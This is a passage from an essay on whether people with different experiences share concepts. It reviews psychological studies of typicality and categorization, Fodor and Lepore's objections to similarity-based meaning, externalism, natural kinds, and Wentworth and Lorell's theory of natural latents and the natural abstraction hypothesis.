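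Many philosophers think a theory with this result must be wrong. In *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, Cain (2013) explains that for Jesse Prinz, any good theory of concepts has to account for the fact that people share many of them, a requirement Prinz calls publicity. One reason for it is that people share a language. If the meaning of a word is the concept a speaker uses it to express, people can share a language only if they share concepts.

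Publicity, the principle that different people can share concepts, cannot by itself refute the argument for inevitable difference. Anyone who accepts the argument can deny that people share concepts and say they get by with similar ones. But publicity does weaken the case for the strictest standard. If people can talk about dogs without having the same memories of them, there is little reason to require the same memories for a shared concept.

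### Typical examples and important features

We might hope that people who meet one of these standards usually come close to meeting the others. Most psychological theories imply that at least intension and typicality are linked. If Ruth thinks physical effort matters most in a sport, she should find hiking more typical than darts, and other people who care about effort should agree with her about which sports are typical.

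In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi (2016) tested this on students at a university in Sicily. For each of six categories (insects, sports, fish, tools, science and vegetables), the students rated how typical 12 examples were on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how important 12 features were for deciding whether something belonged. They repeated both tasks two weeks later. Some students dropped out and the researchers excluded others, including five whose answers were so alike that they might have copied, which left 20.

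A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A student's typicality ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with the same student's ratings two weeks later, but only 0.37 with another student's. For ratings of how important features were, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.32. The students therefore had stable personal views about both typicality and the importance of features.

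Hampton and Passanisi then paired each of the 20 students with every other, making 190 pairs, and measured how closely each pair agreed about typicality and about features. If the two kinds of agreement go together, pairs that agree more than most about which sports are typical should also agree more than most about what matters in a sport. As a baseline, the researchers compared agreement about typicality in one category with agreement about features in another, such as sports and fish. They repeated the test with four more samples.

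| Sample | Students analysed | Correlation within a category | Baseline across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicily, ratings given twice | 20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Sicily, ratings given once | 29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sicily, ratings given once | 28 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sicily, rankings given twice | 23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| London, ten categories | 25 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Only the fourth sample showed any sign of a relation, and it was too weak to be statistically significant. Ratings always contain some noise, which lowers correlations. Given the first sample's reliability figures, even a perfect underlying match would have produced a correlation of only about 0.46. The observed correlation of 0.07 is far below that and no higher than the baseline.

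Given the many-to-one reply, we might expect a weak relation here, because people who use different features can still order examples similarly. But the reply does not explain why there was no relation at all, since people who use the same features should still tend to agree about examples. They may disagree if they have different beliefs about which examples have those features. Hampton, in *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, suggests that people judge typicality from what they have encountered, but judge features by reasoning about how one depends on another. For instance, they may reason that a bird that does not fly will not perch in trees. If so, different experience may affect typicality more directly than intension. The study could not test this, because it did not measure the students' experience.

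Typicality ratings, which Hampton and Passanisi call "extensional", do not settle what belongs in a category. Two people can disagree about whether hiking is a typical sport and still agree that it is one. *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization* (Djalal, Hampton and colleagues, 2018) therefore examines membership. In the first experiment, 16 adults listed the properties of eight categories, such as fruit and bicycles, and then picked out the members of each from 15 pictures. The researchers again found no significant relation between how similar two people's property lists were and how similarly they sorted the pictures.

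But Djalal and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using the properties each person listed to predict how people would sort the pictures. The properties predicted that person's own choices better than they predicted other people's. The same was true in a second experiment, in which people judged properties instead of listing them. A person's intension and extension are therefore connected, even though comparing pairs of people does not reveal it. If Ruth and Karl agree about examples, that is weak evidence that they agree about features.

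### Whether similar meanings are enough

Many philosophers and psychologists think that if two people rarely have exactly the same concept, perhaps they only need similar ones. Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similarity cannot replace identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma, because whether a sentence is true depends on exactly what its words apply to.

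They make a similar point about explaining what people do. If Karl wants a diamond and believes a shop sells diamonds, we can explain why he goes there. If the shop sells only things similar to diamonds, he may well stay home.

In these examples, Ruth's and Karl's concepts could differ slightly. The explanation of Karl's trip requires his own desire and belief to involve the same concept, but it still works if Ruth's concept of a diamond is a little different. Similarly, "Nixon is dead" can be definitely true or false as Ruth uses it even if Karl uses "dead" a little differently. Sharing exactly the same concept matters more when one person reports what the other said or believes. If Karl counts hybrids as dogs and Ruth does not, her report that "Karl saw a dog" may be false in her sense of the word.

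Fodor and Lepore also doubt that anyone could explain what makes two extensions similar. They think it would have to depend on how similar the members are, because male and female college seniors seem to form similar groups even though they have no members in common. But when two people use the same word, we can count the cases they disagree about, as with the grey cards.

Similarity between intensions is harder to define. Fodor and Lepore criticized the philosopher Paul Churchland, among others. Churchland treats a concept as a position in a space with many dimensions. In a simplified space for faces, for example, one dimension could be nose width, and two faces are similar if their positions are close together. Churchland wanted to explain similarity between concepts in the same way.

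Fodor and Lepore objected in a 1992 book that positions can be compared only if they are in the same space, and that two people have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same to both. Suppose Ruth and Karl both give dogs a 3 for size and a 2 for fierceness. If Ruth judges fierceness by teeth and Karl by noise, the matching numbers do not make their concepts similar. On this argument, two people's meanings can be similar only if some of their meanings are identical, which is the requirement that similarity was supposed to avoid.

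Two people's concepts may not even have the same dimensions. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that the other person lacks. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* traces this objection to people's "potentially orthogonal histories", meaning that two people's pasts may have nothing in common. The objection is therefore related to the argument that different experience must produce different categories.

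### Comparing the structure of two networks

Churchland's answer was to compare the structure of two spaces without first matching their dimensions. He relied on a method that Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, developed for neural networks. Each network responds to an item with a pattern of activity, and the method works as follows:

1. Show both networks the same items and record each network's patterns.
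2. Within each network, measure the distance between the patterns for every pair of items.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose we could do this for Ruth and Karl. Ruth's patterns for a dog and a wolf are 1 unit apart, those for a dog and a cat are 3 units apart, and those for a wolf and a cat are 4 units apart. If Karl's distances are 2, 6 and 8, the correlation between his distances and Ruth's is 1. The units and the number of dimensions each child uses make no difference. Carnap's railway map used structure in a similar way, but its stations had no names, whereas Laakso and Cottrell know from the start which item produced each pattern.

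The method was tested on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four codes, to imitate species with different senses. Three codes were different ways of writing measurements of the light from each sample. The fourth was the sample's serial number in the database, which contained some information about colour because the samples were in order of colour.

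The correlation between two networks' distances was above 0.87 when they used the same code and above 0.8 when they used different codes based on light measurements. It was somewhat lower when one network used the serial numbers and the other used any other code. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 internal units had an average correlation of about 0.93 with one another if they used the same code. But the correlation between networks that used serial numbers and networks that used light measurements was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained these networks less.

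These results support Churchland less than the high numbers suggest. Two of the codes based on light measurements had almost the same structure before any learning, so networks using them could be expected to end up alike. The serial numbers were the real test of different senses, and agreement was weakest there. All the networks also learned from the same samples with the same colour names. The experiments therefore show that learners with different senses can develop similar structures, but they don't show that learners who have encountered different things will do so.

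Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland answered the wrong question. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, but Laakso and Cottrell's method concerns how systems with different numbers of units can be in similar states. Each dimension in a network is the activity of one unit, while each dimension in Churchland's space of meanings is a property such as the width of a nose. Even if we could match brain states across two people, we would still need to show that matching states have similar meanings.

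In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person understands rocks only by how hard, dark and heavy they are. A second person places rocks at the same points on those three dimensions, but also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The second person's conceptual space contains all of the first person's, but it would be odd to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

This example is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that concepts match if one person's space fits inside the other's. It is less damaging to Laakso and Cottrell's method, which uses distances across the whole of each space. If the second person puts rocks closer to animals than to bricks, the distances will reflect that. But their method also needs an argument that similar distances mean similar concepts. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise the related problem that more recent methods of this kind can mislead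 researchers about how the systems they compare work.

How much the argument for inevitable difference matters depends on what sharing a concept requires. If similar meanings are enough, its conclusion may be true but matter little, because people can understand each other with slightly different concepts. If sharing requires identical meanings and every belief contributes to meaning, the conclusion is true and serious. Fodor and Lepore avoid this conclusion by rejecting the assumption about beliefs. They ask why a person's concept of a dog should not get its content from a causal connection with dogs.

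### Sharing a concept through the world and other people

On that suggestion, Ruth and Karl could share a concept because each is connected to dogs, however different their beliefs are. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside their head.

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known account in the 1970s. As Cain describes it, someone points at a sample of water and decides to call that kind of stuff "water". The word then applies to everything of the same kind, which turns out to be H₂O, even though the speaker knows no chemistry. Two people can therefore mean the same stuff by "water" even if one first met it in a river and the other in a bath.

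Putnam also thought that people rely on one another for what their words mean. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he held that "elm" still meant elms when he used it, because other speakers could tell the difference. Tyler Burge gave a similar example about a man who says he has arthritis in his thigh. A doctor tells him arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the man had a false belief about arthritis, not a private concept of some other disease.

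Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, applies this view to people who believe that snakes are slimy. An externalist can say that they have the same concept of a snake as everyone else but are wrong about what snakes are like. Similarly, if Ruth says that all dogs have spots, she may be expressing a false belief about dogs rather than using "dog" to mean "Dalmatian".

For an externalist, then, the extension of Ruth's "dog" can differ from the set of animals she would count as dogs. The first step of the argument for inevitable difference fails for words, because what a word applies to depends on more than the speaker's experience and way of learning. The argument could still be right about how Ruth and Karl sort animals, since externalism implies only that one of them is mistaken when they disagree. An externalist can also accept all of Hampton and Passanisi's results. In *Investigating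 Differences*, Hampton notes that such studies may measure people's conceptions of a concept rather than the concept itself.

But pointing at a sample may not settle which kind a speaker means. Cain imagines intelligent reptiles on a distant planet who synthesize a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk. Cain thinks it would not be milk, because no mammal produced it to feed its young. A person who points at a glass of milk and says "that kind of stuff" could mean stuff with the same chemistry or with the same origin and purpose. Unless something in the person's mind determines which they mean, the word has no definite meaning.

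Cain finds the same problem with "dog". If Ruth points at her Dalmatian and means its biological kind, her word may also apply to wolves and foxes. If Karl points at the terrier and means animals that people bred from wolves to guard, herd or hunt, his word excludes wild wolves. They would then disagree about whether "dog" applies to the wolf in the photograph, even though each had pointed at a dog. Each child's meaning may depend on his or her experience, so the argument for inevitable difference can be made again here.

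Deferring to others can help if Ruth and Karl defer to the same people. But a biologist and a town council could classify a wolf-dog hybrid differently, and nobody is an expert on which cards are light grey. Hampton thinks that words whose meaning depends on experts are fairly rare in everyday conversation, and that even names for animals and illnesses often have a looser everyday meaning. Deference also doesn't help us compare learners that have no idea anyone else might know better, such as the pigeons Hampton mentions, which have learned to detect cancer in X-rays about as well as human pathologists.

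People can also share some concepts by learning a definition instead of meeting examples. Hampton recalls serving on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors they had to be sure that the accused had possessed the property, that it had been stolen, and that the accused had known this. Jurors who had never met such a case could all apply the same conditions. They might still disagree about what counts as knowing, so a shared definition helps only as far as people share the concepts in it.

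### Learning from experience and meaning

The reader who objected to Seidoh Worley's draft made the simpler point that learning a word through an experience does not make that experience the word's meaning. Suppose Ruth learned to count to seven with apples and Karl learned with buttons. Neither child's "seven" is about apples or buttons, and both can count the same seven clouds.

The objection shows only that different experiences need not produce different meanings, so we need separate evidence that any particular two people mean the same thing. That evidence is stronger for "seven" than for "dog", because both children get the same answer whatever they count, while Ruth may never have had to decide whether a hybrid is a dog. The smell of the blanket is part of her concept of a dog if a concept includes every association, but if she forgot the smell, few people would say she had forgotten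 what "dog" means.

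## Whether the world itself supplies the groupings

Ruth and Karl get the same answer when they count clouds because there are seven clouds in the sky. Perhaps they also form the same category of dogs because dogs really are a group, which any adequate sample of animals reveals. We already know that different histories can lead to the same category, and this would explain why they do.

### Natural kinds

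Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a group that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains. Chemical elements are the usual example, since every atom of gold has 79 protons regardless of people's interest in gold.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith used copper to explain how kinds help people learn. Someone who tests one piece and concludes that all copper conducts electricity does as well as someone who tests many, because copper is uniform in this respect. Two chemists who have never handled the same piece will therefore reach the same conclusion. This many-to-one result depends on the copper as well as on how the chemists learn.

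Dogs vary more than samples of copper do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts essentialism, for which chemical elements are the main example, with the view that kinds such as biological species are clusters of properties. Richard Boyd, who developed the cluster view, held that some mechanism makes the properties of a kind tend to occur together, although no single property is necessary, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. Boyd expected such kinds to have vague boundaries. A wolf-dog hybrid therefore does not count against his account, but the account does not settle what Ruth and Karl should call one.

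Natural kinds can exist without contradicting the argument for inevitable difference. Gold atoms had 79 protons long before anyone could count them, yet people who had handled different yellow metals could disagree about which were gold. But realists usually add that people can discover these kinds. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, they think concepts of natural kinds are central to human thought because people use them to identify real groupings. Realists who add this claim deny premise 2a, that different experience always produces different categories.

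### Clusters in a space of properties

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, pictures each object as a point in a space with a dimension for every property, such as mass, volume and colour, so similar things are close together. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters near one another, while penguins and ostriches lie further out. Yudkowsky thinks people formed the category "bird" after observing clusters that already existed. A definition such as "feathered flying things" is wrong about penguins, but it works if it leads a listener to the right cluster.

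If the gaps between clusters are wide, it hardly matters exactly where a learner puts a boundary. Suppose dogs average 0 on some measurement and wolves average 10, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Dogs and wolves are equally common where Ruth lives, but dogs are 99 times as common where Karl lives. Each child puts the boundary where an animal is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf. The second row of the table shows what happens if wolves average only 2.

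| Wolves' average | Ruth's boundary | Karl's boundary | Dogs they disagree about | Wolves they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.46 | about 1 in 4 million | about 1 in 400,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.30 | 16% | 74% |

The children's histories differ in the same way in both rows. When the clusters are far apart, almost no animal falls between the two boundaries, but when the clusters overlap, Ruth and Karl disagree about most wolves. Clusters can therefore explain agreement about robins and penguins, but not about light grey cards, because the shades of grey have no gaps.

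Whether two things are close also depends on how we measure them. Suppose one animal is 50 centimetres tall and weighs 10 kilograms, a second is the same height but weighs 30 kilograms, and a third is the same weight as the first but 60 centimetres tall. If we plot centimetres against kilograms, the first animal is 20 units from the second and 10 from the third. If we switch to millimetres, it is still 20 units from the second but 100 from the third, so the second is now its nearest neighbour.

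Yudkowsky places the birds so that the distances between them match people's judgments of their similarity as closely as possible. People may therefore agree about the clusters partly because they share the sense of similarity that Quine thought they were born with.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) offers a better reply, which is to look for clusters that appear under almost any wide choice of properties. We could group animals by their genomes, or by their faces, fur and barks, and find a cluster of dogs either way. Another reply is to use only probabilities instead of distances, because probabilities do not depend on units. An animal is as likely to be 500 millimetres tall as 50 centimetres tall.

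### Natural latents

A *latent* is something that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation:* The parts of the system are independent given the latent. Once a learner knows the latent, observing one part does not help it predict another.
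2. *Redundancy:* The learner can recover the latent from any one part alone.

For two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, we can write mediation as

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

and redundancy as

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is a learner's uncertainty, in bits, about the latent Λ after seeing only X₁, and ε is a small allowance for error.

A weaker version of redundancy requires only that the learner can recover the latent when any one part is missing. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates this with a biased die, where 999 rolls give approximately the same information about the bias as 1,000. With only two parts, the weaker and stronger versions are the same, because leaving out one part leaves only the other.

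Suppose Ruth has a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. If her first flip is heads, the chance that the second will be heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the flips are not independent for her. But if she already knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance of heads on the second flip stays at 60% whatever the first flip was, so the bias satisfies mediation.

Whether the bias satisfies redundancy depends on the number of flips. With three flips, it fails even the weaker version. Leaving out one flip leaves two, and if both are heads, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the coin favours tails. The bias is therefore not a natural latent over three flips. Suppose instead that Ruth flips the coin 2,000 times and treats the first 1,000 flips as one part and the rest as the other. If the true bias is 60%, each part will show between 57% and 63% heads about 95% of the time,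 so she can approximately recover the bias from either part.

Other summaries of the 2,000 flips meet only one of the conditions.

| Summary | Are the two parts independent given it? | Can Ruth recover it from either part? |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often in the first part | No | Nearly always |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| The complete record of the first part | Yes | No |

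If Ruth knows only that heads came up more often, the two parts are not independent, because 900 heads in the first part would lead her to expect more heads in the second than 550 would. The complete record contains too much, because it includes the order of the flips in the first part, which she cannot recover from the second. The bias contains roughly all the information that the two parts share, and nothing else.

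The result depends on how precisely Ruth states the bias. If the bias is 60% and she rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, she gets the same answer from both parts more than 99% of the time, but the exact share of heads in one part still helps her predict the other. If she rounds to the nearest single point, the exact share adds little, but she gets the same answer from both parts only about 18% of the time. Two learners with different flips can therefore agree closely about a natural latent without agreeing exactly, as with the boundary between light and dark grey cards.

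### From coins to dogs

For dogs, the latent consists of the general properties of dogs, such as usually having four legs. A single dog may have three, so *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats large random groups of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts. Each group gives nearly the same estimate of these properties. Once those properties are known, the dogs in one group provide almost no further information about the dogs in another. People can therefore mostly agree about what "dog" refers to, even though they have seen different dogs.

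But Ruth and Karl have each met only three dogs, so their samples are more like three flips than 1,000. The essay's answer is that people do nearly all the work of learning a word before they hear it, by noticing patterns that other people also notice. That leaves only a few possible meanings, so one to five labelled examples are usually enough. One reader added that a child who hears "dog" already knows about heads, eyes and legs, and only has to notice a few ways dogs differ from other mammals.

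This answer works better for Karl's varied dogs than for Ruth's Dalmatians. Another reader of the essay imagined someone living where all the trees are firs. That person's idea of a tree would include everything that firs share, so it would not fit an acacia. Similarly, Ruth's idea of a dog may include spots, so an adequate sample has to be varied as well as large.

A third reader pointed out that a group such as grey dogs with three legs has a natural latent, just as dogs do, and that no learner could keep track of all such groups. Ruth still needs an inductive bias to prefer "dogs" to "grey three-legged dogs", so natural latents do not remove underdetermination.

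Defining dogs by the general properties of dogs may also seem circular, but the essay replies that ordinary clustering methods are circular in the same way. A program starts with a tentative grouping, works out each group's properties, reassigns the items and repeats. It usually settles on one of a few solutions, and most clusters match from one run to the next. Not all of them do, because some collections, like Ruth's and Karl's pebbles, have more than one equally good grouping.

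### When one learner's summary determines another's

Quine argued that two theories can make all the same predictions and still describe the world in completely different terms. In the same way, Ruth and Karl might expect exactly the same things to happen but explain them with unrelated concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents prevent this, under three assumptions:

1. Ruth and Karl make the same predictions about two parts of the world.
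2. They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
3. Each of them has a summary that satisfies mediation.

By the theorem, Ruth can guarantee that Karl's summary determines hers, whichever summary he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because Karl's summary must include everything in Ruth's. By mediation, his summary contains all the information that one part carries about the other. Ruth can work out her summary from either part alone, so everything in it is information that the parts share.

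To see why the redundancy condition is necessary, suppose Karl uses the complete record of the first part as his summary. This satisfies mediation, because someone who has that record learns nothing more about the second part by looking at the first. The complete record of the second part would also satisfy mediation. If both records have to determine Ruth's summary, she must be able to recover it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

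Ruth's own summary also has to satisfy mediation. Otherwise, as a reader noted in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, she could get the guarantee with a constant, such as always answering "7", because any summary determines a constant.

If both summaries are natural latents, each determines the other, so they contain the same information. The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example with two batches of 1,000 flips, knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

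The theorem by itself does not refute premise 2a, because it starts with learners who already make the same predictions. Ruth and Karl might come to make the same predictions by sampling the same source for long enough, as in the convergence theorems, but not if Ruth sees only Dalmatians. A natural latent does not always exist. When one does, the theorem rules out a different possibility, that learners who agree in all their predictions might still have concepts that neither could translate into the other's.

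In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth goes well beyond the theorem and proposes that most human concepts summarize the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. A wide range of minds, however they work, would therefore converge on roughly the same concepts. If this is right, premise 2a is false for most human concepts, even across very different kinds of learner. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a similar claim about neural networks.

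### Who chooses the parts

Probabilities solve the problem of units, but they still depend on how a learner divides the world into parts. In the example of the eight animals, suppose half of all animals bark and have spots, and the other half are silent and plain. If voice is one part and coat the other, the group an animal belongs to is a natural latent. Ruth can recover the group from either part, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one part from the other.

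We can replace coat with the artificial attribute "matched", which applies to animals that both bark and have spots, or do neither. Every animal is matched, so we learn nothing about an animal's voice from this part. The two parts are already independent, and there is no group left to find. Both descriptions contain the same information about the same animals, but only the division into voice and coat gives a natural latent that separates the groups.

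The usual reply is to choose parts that are far apart in space or time, such as different regions of a gas or different groups of dogs. According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, many divisions of this kind should give approximately the same latent. That is plausible for gases, but less clear for a single animal. Another reader objected that you can't tell from any individual atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog. The essay's defenders conceded that the strong version of redundancy is not right for most everyday concepts and that the correct condition is still being researched.

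### Sailors, biologists and dolphins

Even if the world contains clusters, people may choose among them according to what they want to know. Ancient sailors, for example, had good reason to want one word for the finned creatures they saw in the sea, including dolphins. In another 2008 essay, however, which MinibearRex summarizes in *Seq Rerun Where to Draw the Boundary?*, Yudkowsky told people who put dolphins on a list of fish to admit their mistake.

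In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, Zack Davis (2019) accepts the sailors' category but denies that people can draw boundaries wherever they like. Dolphins cluster with fish on the properties that water-dwelling animals share, such as fins and a streamlined shape, and with horses and monkeys on the properties that mammals share. Davis also gives a numerical example in which a point is close to one cluster on its first two dimensions and to a different cluster on its last two.

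According to Davis, people's values may determine which properties they attend to, but the world determines which things cluster on those properties. A sailor who hears that an unfamiliar animal lives in the water can correctly expect it to have fins. But if the animal is a dolphin, the sailor would be wrong to expect it to lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do.

People who ignore the clusters make worse predictions. Davis imagines two groups of things, one centred on the coordinates (1, 2, 3) and the other on (2, 4, 6). Someone merges them under one name, then sees a thing whose first coordinate is 2. The correct prediction for the other two coordinates is 4 and 6, but a person who used only the merged category would predict the averages, 3 and 4.5. To do better, the person has to keep track of the two groups separately, whatever they call them.

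This is a good reply to the claim that any boundary is as good as any other, but people can still disagree about which properties matter. Biologists' interest in ancestry does not settle the dolphin question either. A later essay, *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, quotes Soares's 2021 argument that if "fish" has to mean a whole branch of the family tree, all mammals are fish.

A sailor and a biologist could have seen exactly the same animals and still sort them differently. Their purposes are part of their way of learning, *f*, so this difference doesn't support premise 2a. Davis's view implies that 2a is false for two sailors who have seen different dolphins but care about the same properties. However, experience can also affect people's categories by changing what they care about. Ruth may start to distinguish dogs by temperament after one bites her.

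Philosophers disagree about whether groups that people pick out for their own purposes are natural kinds. Promiscuous realists hold that the world contains many real groupings that cut across one another, and that people's interests determine which they use. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) observes that recent accounts make usefulness to people central to what a kind is, and argues that such accounts fit conventionalism, the view that people's choices help to make the kinds, but not traditional realism. A conventionalist can still reject premise 2a, because people with different experience can follow the same conventions.

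People also create some clusters. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters only because manufacturers built them that way. If manufacturers built enough vehicles in between, the clusters would change, but no driver can merge them by thinking about vehicles differently. Similarly, people invent laws, but a newcomer can learn them from many different judges or police officers.

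### Human senses and instruments

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis object that learners may agree because their data come from the same narrow part of the world. People mostly perceive things of moderate size, and they build cameras that record the light they can see and microphones that record the sounds they can hear. They also photograph and write about what interests them. Combining many such datasets would cover more of the world, but would still omit what nobody had the means or interest to record.

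The critics press this point even for temperature, which Wentworth and Lorell use as a standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at a steady temperature, we can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region, and once we know it, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about a distant one. The critics reply that physicists have to choose how finely to divide the molecules' possible states before they can describe the gas by a few large-scale quantities. The entropy they calculate depends on that choice. This objection is stronger for entropy than for temperature, which is the same throughout the gas however they divide the states.

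These critics accept that learners agree, so they too can reject premise 2a for people, but they deny that this agreement proves the groups exist independently of human senses and interests. Their objection matters for a learner that meets only individual molecules, but hardly for Ruth and Karl, who both see dogs at about the same scale. It also suggests that premise 2, that no two learners have the same experience, is true but misleading. Although no two children meet the same dogs, they encounter very similar light, sounds and sizes.

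### Similar learners under similar pressures

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from 2026, is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that learners tend to form the same concepts if they learn in similar surroundings, have similar tasks and face similar limits. The analogy is to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both have to swim fast without wasting energy. Memory is one of the limits learners face. Storing what dogs have in common, plus a few differences, takes much less memory than storing every dog separately.

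Similar pressures do not always produce similar results. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and evolved a very different body. Similarly, whether two learners form the same concept may depend on how they learn. The hypothesis predicts that aliens would probably discover arithmetic, because they live in the same physical universe. Aliens about our size would likely also have categories such as solid objects and containers, and those who studied life on Earth would likely have categories for apples and chairs.

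Image-recognition programs show that such agreement can be fragile. A program may label nearly all the same photographs "apple" as people do, yet label one of them "toaster" after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues trained programs to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. The changes that made these programs give wrong answers made more sense to people. For example, one program changed its answer from "elephant" to "dinosaur" only when the altered picture showed the elephant in green and with spikes. Agreement with people therefore depended on the programs' design as well as on what was in the pictures.

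On this view, premise 2a is false when learners and their learning conditions are similar enough, but the world may not force very different learners to agree. Evidence that similar learners form similar categories fits both hypotheses, so it cannot favour the stronger one. To test the stronger hypothesis, researchers would need learners that differ in their senses, tasks and ways of learning, as well as in the examples they learn from.

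The weaker hypothesis is enough to explain how Ruth and Karl could agree about nearly every dog, even if an alien would group the same animals differently. They have similar eyes and brains, live among similar animals and learn the word "dog" from people who already use it. But neither hypothesis implies that they will agree about a wolf-dog hybrid, which lies between two clusters.

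## What people with different experience share

If similar eyes, similar surroundings and a common language are enough to make people's categories agree, people who have led different lives should still agree about a great deal. Some researchers have tested this by looking for differences among people who seem alike, and others by looking for agreement between people with very different experience, such as sighted people and people blind from birth.

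### How far people differ about finches

For a 2023 paper, Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarity, half of them among ten animals and half among ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they said which was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

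When asked the same questions twice, people gave the same answer both times on 88% of them, so they were not answering at random. Agreement between different people averaged only 50%. Marti and colleagues take this to mean that any two randomly chosen people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

Reading the 50% as the average share of pairs who agree cannot be quite right. Each question had two possible answers, so about half of all pairs agree even when people split evenly, and more agree when the split is uneven. If 90% of people choose the same answer, 82% of pairs agree (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). The average could be 50% only if nearly every question split people evenly, but on some questions more than 80% of people gave the same answer. The reported figure for one word is 33%, which is too low to be a share of agreeing pairs. The 50% must therefore come from some other measure of agreement,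 and we should not put much weight on it.

The main analysis does not depend on that figure. A statistical model sorted people who had the same target into clusters with similar answers. It used the 88% to allow for people's inconsistency, and it was weighted toward few clusters, adding one only when the answers justified it. The model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues treat each cluster as a different variant of the concept.

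Marti and colleagues then estimated how many variants their sample had missed, with a method ecologists use to count species. If a biologist catches many species only once, there are probably more that the biologist hasn't caught. In its basic form, the method adds about *a*²/(2*b*) to the number of clusters found, where *a* is the number of clusters with one member and *b* is the number with two. If a sample contains ten clusters, including four with one person and two with two people, the estimate is about 10 + 16/4 = 14. Depending on the word, they estimated between about 5 and 50 variants in the population.

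A large number of variants matters less if most people share the same one. The chance that two random people had the same variant ranged from 14% to 70% across animals and from 13% to 33% across politicians. So for at least one animal, most pairs of people shared a variant.

People did not realize how much they differed. They typically guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose only on the questions where agreement was highest.

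In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and do not have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The model estimated 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, close to the earlier numbers. Marti and colleagues point out, however, that some people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

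These experiments are good evidence that people's concepts differ in ways that last at least from one question to the next, but not that the extensions of those concepts differ. Suppose Ruth says a seal is more like a whale than a penguin, because seals and whales are both mammals, and Karl says it is more like a penguin, because both come ashore. If they disagreed like this often enough, they would be in different clusters, yet they could still agree about which animals are seals.

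The experiments also cannot show that experience causes the differences, because nobody measured the participants' experience. Two people may be in different clusters because one grew up near a zoo, or because one thinks of size first and the other of habitat. Marti and colleagues describe their participants as relatively homogeneous, so a more varied group might differ more, but a larger difference would still not identify the cause.

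### Cups, bowls and borderline cases

Other studies come closer to measuring extensions. As Martí and colleagues describe one study, the linguist William Labov asked people in 1973 whether objects of various heights and widths were cups or bowls. People largely agreed about the very tall or very wide objects and disagreed more as the proportions became moderate. We would expect this pattern if each person has a slightly different boundary between cups and bowls. Two people can use "cup" for years without noticing the difference, because most cups are not close to either person's boundary.

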